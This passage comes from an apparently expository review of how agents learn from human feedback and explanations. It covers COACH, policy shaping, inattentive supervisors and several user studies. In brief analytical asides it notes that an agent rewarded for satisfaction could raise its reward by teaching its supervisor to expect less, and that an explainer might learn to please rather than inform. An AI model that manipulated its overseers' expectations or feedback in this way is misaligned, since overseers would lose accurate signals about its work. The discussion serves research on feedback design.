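On this reading, the proposal deserves +2 at first but −3 once the agent has learned the best plan. The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the score. The same reading also explains why trainers praise less as an agent improves, since an action that has become normal no longer has any advantage.

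The dog experiment only partly supports this formula. Under the formula, people who had already seen the acceptable route twice should have given scores near zero, because the dog's behavior hadn't changed, but their average was the lowest of the three groups. They seem to have judged the dog against both its past behavior and what they wanted from it.

Misreading scores can undo earlier learning. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards that added up to a large score. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so the robot's estimated score for staying still fell below its estimated score for moving. With COACH, the same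 reward would have strengthened the behaviour. COACH also learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how to score for it.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people score an action's immediate reward, its agreement with the right behaviour, or its advantage. They propose a variant, E-COACH, and prove that it converges with all three kinds of score. An agent may therefore not need to know exactly which kind it is getting, although the proof doesn't guarantee that it will learn within the few rounds that a supervisor will tolerate.

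The third approach ignores the size of the score and treats it as a label that may be wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that a person knows the right action but that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct only with probability C. Starting from even odds,

chance that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Each net approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C). If the person is right 80% of the time, three net approvals give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98% confidence. If the person is right only 55% of the time, the same three approvals give 65%, and the agent would need 21 to reach 98%. The proposal worth 6 counts as wrong throughout, because a better one exists.

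In simulations of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, this method usually matched or beat methods that convert labels into rewards, and nobody had to decide how many points an approval should earn. Its weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out that someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. If a supervisor has misread the map, three approvals of the same route may be no stronger evidence than one, and the agent should be closer to 80% confident than 98%.

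The formula also treats every label as equally reliable. The scouts' logistic curve is more realistic here, because it predicts that most mistakes will happen when a proposal is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The scouts' approach is also better for an agent that has to plan routes it has never shown anyone, because weights on features carry over to new plans, while a label on one action applies only to the situation in which it was given.

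### What a rejection leaves open

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish evaluative feedback, which only judges what the agent did, from corrective feedback, which also indicates what it should have done. A rejection is purely evaluative, so the agent has to guess which part of the proposal was wrong and what the supervisor would have preferred.

The literal update attributes a rejection to every feature in proportion to how much the proposal affected it. In the worked round, a rejection raises the weight on circuits from 0.25 to 0.30 and the weight on gold only to 0.26. But the supervisor may have objected only to losing the gold. The right second proposal can help show which explanation is more likely. If the scout now offers a route that has the same effects on time and circuits but keeps the gold, and the supervisor accepts it, the weights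 become (0.27, 0.21, 0.25, 0.27), with time and gold above their starting values and circuits below.

Guessing the wrong alternative can do more damage, because it can lead the scouts to move the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose the supervisor cares mostly about speed, with true weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and rejects the proposal, which would save 0.4 units of time, after noticing a route that would save 0.7. The scouts compare the proposal only with plans that leave it out, so they conclude that the supervisor cares less about time than they thought and cut that weight from 0.25 to 0.20. More rejections like this would make their proposals even slower.

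Cederborg and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simulated teacher for Pac-Man. The teacher knew one strategy that always won, and it marked any other move as wrong, even if that move would also have led to a win. An agent learning from 26 human volunteers averaged 413 points on the harder board, compared with 372 for the simulated teacher and 354 with no teacher. The researchers suggest that people were willing to approve of several good strategies. A supervisor with one plan in mind may therefore give less useful verdicts than one who judges only whether the proposal is good enough.

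### Silence and unread approvals

Sometimes the supervisor doesn't answer. The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' study stayed silent on an average of 30% of Pac-Man's moves, although they had time to judge each one. TAMER learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training, satisfied with the result. COACH also leaves behaviour unchanged, which fits its premise that no score is due when the agent does what it usually does.

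Silence can still be evidence if the supervisor is more likely to comment on some actions than on others. Suppose they comment on 90% of bad actions but only 60% of good ones. Silence then follows 10% of bad actions and 40% of good ones, so it multiplies the odds that an action was good by four, as much as an explicit approval from someone who is right 80% of the time. If the supervisor mainly gives praise, silence suggests that the action was bad. The agent therefore has to learn which actions the supervisor tends to comment on, and know that the supervisor was watching.

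Designers could instead tell people what their silence will mean, but this can make the feedback worse. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. On the harder board, the agent's average score fell from 413 to 371 with the first instruction and barely changed, at 410, with the second. The first instruction also asked people to press the "correct" button only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, which may have led them to hold back useful approvals.

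An approval that the supervisor gave without reading the proposal is really silence in disguise. Policy shaping's C does not describe this well, because it makes mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections equally likely, whereas an inattentive supervisor mostly errs by accepting. Let a be the chance that the supervisor reads a proposal, p the chance that they accept it if they do, and r the chance that they accept it if they don't. Then

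chance of acceptance = a × p + (1 − a) × r.

The table assumes that supervisors accept every proposal they don't read, so r is 1. A supervisor who reads a proposal accepts it 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. The agent starts with even odds that a proposal is good.

| Share of proposals the supervisor reads | 100% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that a proposal is good after one approval | 80% | 60% | 52% |
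| Confidence after three approvals | 98% | 77% | 55% |
| Confidence after one rejection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected information gain per verdict (bits) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Inattention drains approvals of meaning but leaves rejections at full strength, since a supervisor like this can only reject what they have read. The same correction works for the scouts' literal update. The step after a rejection stays as it was, while the step after an acceptance shrinks by the factor

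a × p / (a × p + 1 − a),

which is the probability that the supervisor read the proposal, given that they accepted it. If the commander in the worked round reads half of all proposals, this factor is 0.27, and an acceptance moves the weights only to (0.27, 0.23, 0.25, 0.25).

Without the correction, an agent that proposes its best plan can reinforce its own priorities. The plan will usually favour the features to which the agent already gives the most weight. Each time the supervisor approves a plan without reading it, the agent raises those weights further, and its next proposal favours the same features even more. The supervisor's values do not affect this process until the supervisor reads a proposal and rejects it.

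The agent can't work out from the approval rate alone what share of its proposals a supervisor reads. A supervisor who approves 90% of proposals might read all of them and like nine in ten, or might read one in five, like half of those and approve the rest without reading them. To tell these supervisors apart, the agent needs other evidence, such as how long they spend on each proposal or whether they catch one that is obviously bad.

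### When the supervisor's values change

Most of these methods assume that the supervisor wants the same thing throughout. The missions in the scout game never change during play, and Li and colleagues' 2026 algorithm also treats the person's values as fixed. An agent that assumes this becomes harder to correct over time. Suppose it keeps proposing fast routes to a supervisor who accepts 80% of them if the supervisor favours speed and 20% if the supervisor favours caution. After 20 acceptances in a row, the agent would need 20 rejections to return to even odds between the two preferences.

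A *Bayes filter* avoids this by allowing, before each update, for the possibility that the supervisor's preference has changed since the last round. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a switch in each round, its confidence that the supervisor favours speed levels off at about 96%, however many acceptances it receives. One rejection then lowers it to 63%, and a second to 28%. However, a single careless rejection also has a large effect, since the agent cannot immediately tell a slip from a change of mind. The scouts' update behaves similarly if the learning rate stays constant, because it keeps no count of past verdicts that could outweigh a new one.

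A supervisor's scores can change even when their values have not. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and the virtual dog experiment later showed that people score the same step differently depending on what came before. If an agent took less praise as a change in values, it would abandon a plan that the supervisor had only come to expect.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that agents track these expectations too. Their agent would use a Bayes filter to estimate a person's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction from cues such as speech, facial expression and posture. How likely these are to change in each round would depend on what the agent had just done, including whether it had kept the person waiting. The agent would be rewarded for both task progress and the person's satisfaction, so it might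 work more slowly for a while to win back trust.

This is a research proposal, and its only experiment tests one of the assumptions behind it. Students were told to drive a four-legged robot around obstacles either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The result confirms that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of its abilities, but not that an agent can track a person's values as they change.

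The proposal also lets the agent influence its own reward. Tsoi and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people judge results against what they expected, and note that an agent might sometimes pleasantly surprise people by exceeding low expectations. An agent rewarded for satisfaction could therefore raise its reward either by doing better work or by teaching its supervisor to expect less. Tsoi and colleagues accept that a model good enough to help the agent do better work also makes it possible for the agent to lower expectations, and argue that designers can build safeguards only if they model this influence explicitly.

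## Explaining the gains and costs of a proposal

A route drawn on a map shows the commander where a scout wants to go, but not how much time the route would save or what the team would give up by taking it. The scouts can forecast both. Yuan and colleagues had the scouts attach explanations to their proposals and tested experimentally whether the explanations helped the scouts learn the commander's value weights.

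### How the scouts build an explanation

The content of an explanation comes from the planner, which already has the forecast gains and costs of each route, the state of the map and the scouts' current estimate of the weights. This information fills the gaps in template sentences. Each template has attributes, such as whether it names a target or compares the plan with an alternative.

A brief explanation gives only the main benefit. In one example, Scout 1 proposes a blue route, "which is in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". A full explanation adds the drawbacks. In the example, the scout wants "to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection". It also shows the commander how the scouts' weights are changing. Neither example gives the size of the gains or losses. If all the sampled routes take about the same time, one in the top 1% might save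 only a few seconds.

To choose a template, the explainer estimates what kind of explanation the commander likes. After every round, the commander rates how satisfying the latest proposals and explanations were. The explainer treats these scores as evidence in a *hidden Markov model*, which describes something that changes over time and can only be observed through its effects. Here, the commander's taste in explanations is hidden and the scores are its effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the explainer starts with a 50% estimate that the commander likes comparisons with alternatives. It offers a comparison and gets a high score, which it would expect 80% of the time from a commander who likes comparisons and 40% of the time from one who doesn't. The estimate rises to 67%. If tastes have a 10% chance of changing between rounds, the explainer starts the next round at 63%.

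The satisfaction scores affect only the explanations, not the value weights, so the scouts can't treat a high score for an explanation as approval of the plan. An explainer that optimizes for high scores might still learn to please the commander more than inform them. The experiment can't show whether adapting the wording helped, because no group received explanations from a fixed template.

The explainer also shortens messages that the commander has already seen. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from studies of chimpanzees. Some chimpanzees raise an arm to invite others to play, a gesture that began as the first part of a playful hit and became a signal through repetition.

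An agent can also leave out explanations that the supervisor doesn't need. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues studied drones that recommend paths to a person hunting for treasure. The drones estimate which path the person expects and how much reward the person expects from it. They explain a new recommendation only when it differs enough from those expectations to justify interrupting the person. Ten graduate students watched recordings of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments, from 1 to 5. Explanations averaged 2.34 when given every turn, 2.74 when given every fourth turn, and 4.16 when timed to a mismatch. The last two schedules each gave five explanations in 21 turns, so the difference between their ratings came from the timing.

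### The three-group experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the scouts' explanations on students from two University of California campuses. Each student played the commander in one of the seven missions, and the analysis covers 135 students in three groups of 45. The proposal-only group saw each route with a sentence identifying the scout that proposed it. The brief-explanation group also saw the main benefit, and the full-explanation group saw the benefit, the costs and the changes in the scouts' weights. The scouts planned, chose proposals and learned from verdicts the same way for all three groups.

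The main measure was *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, which compares two rankings of the same items. Four goals form six pairs, and if there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. If the commander ranks the goals as time, circuits, tiles and gold, and the scouts rank them as circuits, time, gold and tiles, four of the six pairs of goals are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so τ is 0.33.

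| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final τ between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Equivalent share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average rounds of communication | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average play time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Average play time divided by average rounds (seconds) | 81 | 82 | 120 |

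In all three groups, the scouts' estimates were better at the end of the game than at the start. Brief and full explanations both led to significantly better estimates than proposals alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. Brief explanations came with most of the improvement and almost no extra time per round, while full explanations added about 38 seconds. These times include answering questionnaires.

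Full explanations helped players understand the scouts. Every two rounds, players set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. In the second half of the game, the full-explanation group was more accurate than the other two groups. The brief-explanation group was more accurate than the proposal-only group only at the end. Players who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start.

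Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Every five rounds, players answered two trust questions: how confident they were in the scouts, and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. With so little at stake in the game, players may have had no reason to distrust the scouts, so the result is weak evidence about trust in an agent that can fail badly.

Yuan and colleagues weakened their analysis by excluding players based on τ, the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. After removing students who failed attention checks, they had 148 players. They then dropped 13 with unusually high or low τ scores, of whom four were in the proposal-only group, two in the brief-explanation group and seven in the full-explanation group. In the most extreme case, where the seven all scored −1 and the four all scored 1, including them would bring the averages to about 0.30 for full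 explanations and 0.27 for proposals alone, leaving almost no difference. Such a lopsided pattern is very unlikely, but an analysis of all 148 players would have been more convincing.

A better τ also doesn't guarantee better plans, because τ compares only the order of the weights. In the earlier example of the direct route and the detour, the supervisor's weights were (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Scouts that estimated them as (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) would have time and circuits in the right order, ahead of the other two goals. But they would score the detour at 0.60 and the direct route at 0.37, so they would propose the route the supervisor likes less. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on team performance to future work.

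### Why the verdicts improved

The scouts used the same learning rule with every player but learned more from those who saw explanations. Explanations can't change the scouts' weights directly, so they must have led players to give more useful verdicts. Extra rounds can't account for the difference, because it was already clear a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds and twelve verdicts.

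Players who understood the scouts' weights may have been able to correct them on purpose. Yuan and colleagues give this reason for having the scouts reveal their beliefs, but the results don't fit it well. Full explanations helped players understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. If understanding led to the corrections, it should also have differed between groups before the scouts' estimates did. The estimates differed by the first quarter of the game, but players' understanding of the scouts did not differ significantly until halfway through.

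Explanations more likely helped players judge the proposals themselves. A commander whose main goal is to save time needs to know whether the blue route is fast, which is hard to tell from a line across unexplored tiles. The brief explanation provides that information. In the noisy-rational formula, this raises the player's β, the reliability of their choices. Suppose proposals are equally likely to be 0.3 points better or 0.3 points worse than doing without them. A player with a β of 2 would judge 65% of them correctly, and each verdict would provide 0.06 bits of information about whether the proposal was good. With a β of 10, the player would judge 95% correctly, and each verdict would provide 0.72 bits.

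On this account, the explanation helps by telling people what the plan will do, and the scout's reason for choosing it may not matter. The experiment can't separate the two, because "this route saves time" is both a consequence and a reason. A fourth group that saw forecasts for all four goals, but wasn't told what the scouts were trying to achieve, would have helped to separate them.

Players may also have used a shortcut, accepting a proposal whenever the explanation named their most important goal. That would work well in this game, where four of the seven missions have one dominant goal, but badly for a supervisor with more balanced priorities, who needs to know the disadvantages of a fast route. Brief and full explanations performed equally in the game, but they may therefore not do so in tasks with closer trade-offs.

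Yuan and colleagues suggest two other reasons the extra detail didn't help the scouts. With only eight possible combinations of verdicts, a player may not need to know much to find the best one. Players may also have been too busy with the map and three scouts to use the extra detail. The second suggestion fits *Wait But Why* (2021), which reports that informed audiences benefit from explanations but lack the cognitive resources to process answers to "why" questions in real time.

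The scouts ignored the explanations when interpreting the verdicts, using the same β for a player who knew what a route would achieve and for one who was guessing. An agent that has given its supervisor the relevant facts could instead treat the answer as stronger evidence. Merker and colleagues do something similar by assuming that people attend only to the feature the robot has named, so their results combine the effect of the explanation with that of a changed learning rule. Their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), compares versions with and without this kind of weighting to separate the two effects.

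### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

To judge a plan, people sometimes need to know the alternatives as well as the plan's consequences. A supervisor who learns that a delivery will take ten minutes, with 0.8 expected collisions, still doesn't know whether the robot could have done better. The robot in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) addresses this by describing the plans it rejected.

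The robot delivers packages in a building and tries to limit travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. After choosing a route, it looks at each of these concerns in turn and finds the best alternative that improves on that concern by at least a set amount. If that amount is too small, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen route, and the user learns little from it. The robot keeps only routes that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other route is better on one concern without being worse on another. It then fills in a template to tell the user what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

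In one example, the robot turns down a route that is five minutes faster because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. The robot's value weights must therefore treat one collision as worse than a 12.5-minute delay. A supervisor who thinks a collision is only as bad as a ten-minute delay would prefer the faster route, and can now see the disagreement.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a list of prices, such as a dollar for every second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. The control group saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

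The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). In the statistical model, a typical person's accuracy rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the person's priorities, and from 44% to 75% when it didn't. Without explanations, then, people whose priorities differed from the robot's noticed that a better route existed less than half the time, and they were no less confident in those cases.

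This shows that people can benefit from being told more than the consequences of the proposed plan, but it doesn't show that they need the robot's reasons. The explanations also included the consequences of other plans, so participants could have weighed these by their own priorities and ignored the robot's statement that a gain "is not worth" a loss. People may mainly need to know what else was possible.

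If the agent names an alternative, it should also find a rejection easier to interpret, because the supervisor is more likely to have compared the proposal with that alternative than with some other plan the agent would have to guess.

### Outcomes or evidence

An agent can justify a plan by what it will achieve or by the evidence that led the agent to choose it. Luebbers and colleagues compared the two in their treasure hunt. Some players saw the expected outcomes of the old and new paths, such as the number of moves needed to find a treasure. Others saw the probabilities of finding treasure at different places on the map, and a control group got recommendations without justification. After exclusions, 91 people had two rounds of 60 turns to dig up as many treasures as they could.

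| | Expected outcomes | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the recommendation | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move (seconds) | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw expected outcomes followed the drones most often and found the most treasure, but trusted the system significantly less than those who saw the evidence. Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to which explanation helps people do a task. They may better reflect whether people feel they understand how the agent reached its recommendation.

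The players did better largely because the drones gave good advice, and the more often they followed it, the more treasure they found. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with a less competent agent, outcome-based explanations could lead people to accept bad recommendations. These explanations give predictions, and a player who sees only a prediction has little to check it against. The researchers recommend giving evidence when the person is likely to know better than the agent.

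Persuasion is less likely to explain the results of the scout game. If brief explanations had simply made players accept more proposals, the extra approvals would have reinforced the scouts' existing estimates instead of bringing them closer to the missions. Luebbers and colleagues measured how often people followed advice, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured whether people's answers contained useful information about their goals.

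### Explanations between teammates

A person and a robot acting together may agree completely on the goal and still fail because they have different plans for reaching it. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other on the left or on the right, as long as they both choose the same side. In game theory, each arrangement is a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither person can do better by changing sides alone. A robot can use an explanation to tell the person which arrangement it is planning for.

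*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces such explanations. It groups many recorded or simulated runs of a task into a few distinct strategies. For each strategy, it finds landmark states, which are situations that every run in the group passes through. The robot shows its partner pictures of these landmarks, along with short descriptions by ChatGPT of what each player does to get from one to the next.

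The researchers tested the method on two computer games. In a maze, the person and the robot each have to collect a jewel from behind a door that stays open only while the other stands on a button. In a navigation game, the person and two robots have to reach their own goals without colliding. Participants saw landmark pictures, a video that paused at the landmarks, an ordinary video of the strategy, or no explanation. The researchers recruited 49 people, but technical errors left 43 to analyse in each game, with 7 to 14 in each condition.

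In the maze, people who saw either form of landmark explanation finished their first game significantly faster than people who saw no explanation, while ordinary video did not significantly help. In the navigation game, all three kinds of explanation helped. The maze depends on doing things in the right order, and that order may be easier to pick out from a few labelled moments than from continuous motion. In the maze, but not in the navigation game, people also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often with landmark pictures than with ordinary video.

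Over the next few games, the robot suggested its other strategies one by one. People who received landmark explanations tried more strategies in both games than people who received none. In the maze, those without explanations tended to repeat whatever had worked first. Pandya and colleagues expected the experience of trying more strategies to help when participants finally met a new robot that chose a strategy at random without announcing it. The experience made no significant difference in either game, probably because everyone had practised enough by then.

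In the scout game, the groups still differed at the end, even after practice. A player in the maze sees at once whether standing on a button was the right move and can do something else next time. But the commander in the scout game can't explore the ground or test other routes, so experience is a weaker substitute for an explanation of what a plan will achieve. This makes explanations more valuable to a supervisor than to a practised teammate.

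A person working with an agent has less time to read its explanations than someone who only watches. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 30 people built a house in Minecraft with an agent that gathered materials. The agent gave no explanation, a short status message about what it was doing, or a decision tree showing the rules behind its choices. In a separate study of 48 people who only watched the game, both kinds of explanation helped viewers understand the agent's decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next.

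That better understanding did not make people build faster. Among the 13 slower players, status messages shortened the building time, but decision trees did not. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without them, and longer still when the agent also displayed its guesses about what they were doing. The researchers grouped the players after seeing how quickly they built alone, so the difference needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Players nevertheless rated the agent with decision trees as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing.

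## Saying what the agent is unsure of, and correcting its reasons

The explanations in the scout game helped commanders judge the proposed routes, but commanders could still only accept or reject the routes. Explanations can also let people give more detailed feedback. The agent can name the feature it is unsure about so that the supervisor can show it how to handle that feature, or it can give the reason for a choice and let the supervisor correct that reason.

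### Unimportant features and neglected ones

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding the arm through the motion ten times. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about that distance, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* explains why the demonstrations cannot settle this. It gives each feature its own β in the noisy-rational formula, to represent how much attention the person paid to that feature:

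chance of a demonstration ∝ exp(sum of β × weight × value, over all the features).

Each β appears only multiplied by a weight, so a weight of zero and a β of zero predict the same demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help tell the two cases apart.

The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, has four steps:

1. A language model judges which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the robot ignores the rest.
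2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom tried to control the feature and some of whom did not.
3. It names the feature that the person probably neglected, says that it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
4. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, with a low β for the neglected feature in the original set and a high one in the new set. For the other features, it does the opposite.

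The robot uses the simulations to estimate how much variation to expect. For example, it might start with a 50% probability that the person wasn't controlling the distance from the laptop. If the variation it observes in that distance is eight times as likely from demonstrators who ignored the laptop as from those who avoided it, the probability rises to 89%.

In the first step, the language model discards some features before the person has any say. If the person has an unusual reason to care about one of them, the robot will never ask about it. The researchers suggest that a future version could name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations.

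### Why naming the feature helped

The researchers tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Every participant taught the robot in three ways. The robot only asked for demonstrations in the first, carried out the motion it had learned so far before asking in the second, and named the neglected feature in the third. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

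The robot learned new weights from these and a fixed set of flawed demonstrations. The main result is the change in the true reward of the motions it then chose, as a fraction of the range of rewards across all the test motions.

| | No guidance | Watching the robot first | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

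Only the named feature led to an improvement, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant but only about 4% of the range. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Participants had to guide the same arm through the same motion however the robot asked. Some liked watching the robot first because it gave them a concrete motion to fix. One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

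The learning rule also differed between kinds of request in the main comparison, because the robot applied the attention weights from step 4 only when it had named a feature. When it treated all demonstrations alike, the change in reward with a named feature was −0.017, almost the same as for the other two kinds of request. When it applied the attention weights to all three kinds, the differences between them were no longer significant.

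The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly because the robot could use it to interpret the demonstrations. Participants who heard a feature named focused on it and paid less attention to the others. In the task about distance from people, their distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance. A robot that treated these as ordinary demonstrations would conclude that the laptop hardly mattered.

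The attention weights also helped when the robot had not named a feature. The reason is less clear, since people who had watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Perhaps the weights also make the robot disregard what the original demonstrations suggested about the neglected feature, which is useful whatever the person does next.

The study also did not test the most obvious way the method could fail, because the robot always named the right feature. If it named the wrong one, people might pay even less attention to the feature it had failed to learn, and the robot would give their new demonstrations little weight on that feature.

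Even when the robot names the right feature, people can interpret the name differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance from the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. They all had the same instructions, but the robot would have learned different weights from their demonstrations. The later method of Merker and colleagues, which names a feature and then asks people to choose between two motions, may reduce this problem because people can see what the name refers to. It also spares them another demonstration of something they had already found hard to show.

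### Right for the wrong reasons

An agent can say what it is unsure of only if it has some sign that it is unsure. It may have no such sign if it has learned a wrong reason that usually produces right answers. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, address this problem for programs that sort examples into categories.

Suppose a program learns to recognise clothes from pictures, and every training picture of a shirt happens to have a dark square in one corner. Shown another such picture, the program correctly answers "shirt", but its explanation highlights the square. Someone who saw only the answer would approve it. In explanatory interactive learning, the person can correct the explanation as well:

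1. The program picks an example that it expects to learn from and predicts the category.
2. It highlights the parts of the example that most influenced the prediction. To find them, a tool called LIME tests many variations of the example and fits a simple weighted sum to the program's answers.
3. The person checks the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, they give the right category. If only the explanation is wrong, they mark the highlighted parts that should not matter.
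4. The program copies the example, keeps the category, and changes the marked parts. In this case, it would give the square a random shade in each copy.
5. It retrains with the copies included.

The category stays the same across the copies, whatever the shade of the square. If the program scores pictures with a weighted sum, training on the copies pushes the weight on the square towards zero.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on clothing pictures with small patches in the corners. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the category, while in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the program was 98% accurate on the training pictures and 48% accurate on the test pictures. One altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and five raised it to 86%. Training accuracy fell to 92–94%, as one would expect once the program could no longer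 use the patch shade as a shortcut.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied the method to a network that analysed plants in *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (2020). TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly* reports a similar trade-off in that work. After the correction stage, the detection rate fell slightly, but the network reached its conclusions for the right reasons. A supervisor who looked only at the detection rate would have thought the corrections had made the network worse.

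Correcting an agent's explanations can also resolve ambiguities that marking its answers right or wrong cannot. In another test, Teso and Kersting used coloured grids and two possible rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every grid satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of correct labels could show which rule the person had in mind. Corrected explanations pushed a classifier towards the intended rule when it was designed to rely on few features, but had little effect on a standard version of the same classifier.

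A program supplied the corrections in these tests, and it always found every irrelevant part. Teso and Kersting's human study tested only whether people would notice a wrong reason. Seventeen students watched a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white images by a rule the students already knew. Each of the three sessions showed the same predictions, which were wrong for three rounds and then right for two. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the program had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when its explanations settled on the right pixels and 12% when they did not.

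The explanations can also mislead people. LIME only approximates the program's reasoning, and it can give different explanations of the same prediction, so a person might correct a reason the program never used. Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the paper, that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw attention to irrelevant details. They recommend showing explanations only after some initial rounds, although this delays the chance to correct the worst reasons.

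### How people respond to an agent's reasons

People who can correct an explanation behave differently from Teso and Kersting's simulated annotator. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 online workers to teach a program to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The program asked about people in census data whose income it was unsure of. One group of 12 gave the answers themselves, a second saw the program's prediction and said whether it was correct, and a third also saw a bar chart of the features that had influenced the prediction most. Each worker answered 20 questions from a program that had just begun learning and 20 from one that had already learned from 200 answers.

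The explanations made no significant difference to how much the program learned. In the early stage, its accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points with answers alone, 11.7 with predictions and 11.8 with explanations. But the program learned only from the workers' judgements of income and ignored what they wrote about its reasons, so the experiment tested whether explanations improve people's answers, not whether correcting a program's reasons helps it learn.

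The comments do show what people want to correct. The third group commented on the explanations in 258 of 480 trials, and 142 of those comments were specific enough to use:

| What the comment was about | Comments |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
| How features combine | 10 |
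| The logic of the decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

Teso and Kersting's method handles only the removal of features, which is part of the second row. Most people instead wanted to adjust a feature's weight, often without saying by how much, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Comments on weights typically mentioned only one feature, so a learner should not assume that someone who objects to one reason accepts all the others.

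Still, the explanations broadened what people talked about. Workers who saw only predictions mostly mentioned the person's job, while those who saw explanations also noticed features such as age, race and marriage. Even simple ratings of the explanations were informative, because workers gave lower ones when the program's prediction was wrong.

Explanations also had drawbacks, which depended on the person. When workers saw explanations with the predictions, rather than predictions alone, those who had done well in practice answered more accurately. Those who had done badly answered less accurately and agreed more often with wrong predictions, an effect called anchoring. Explanations raised reported workload only among people with some knowledge of AI, who may have examined them more carefully. They lowered satisfaction only among people who said they did not enjoy effortful thinking. These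 differences between kinds of people are tentative because each group had only 12 people.

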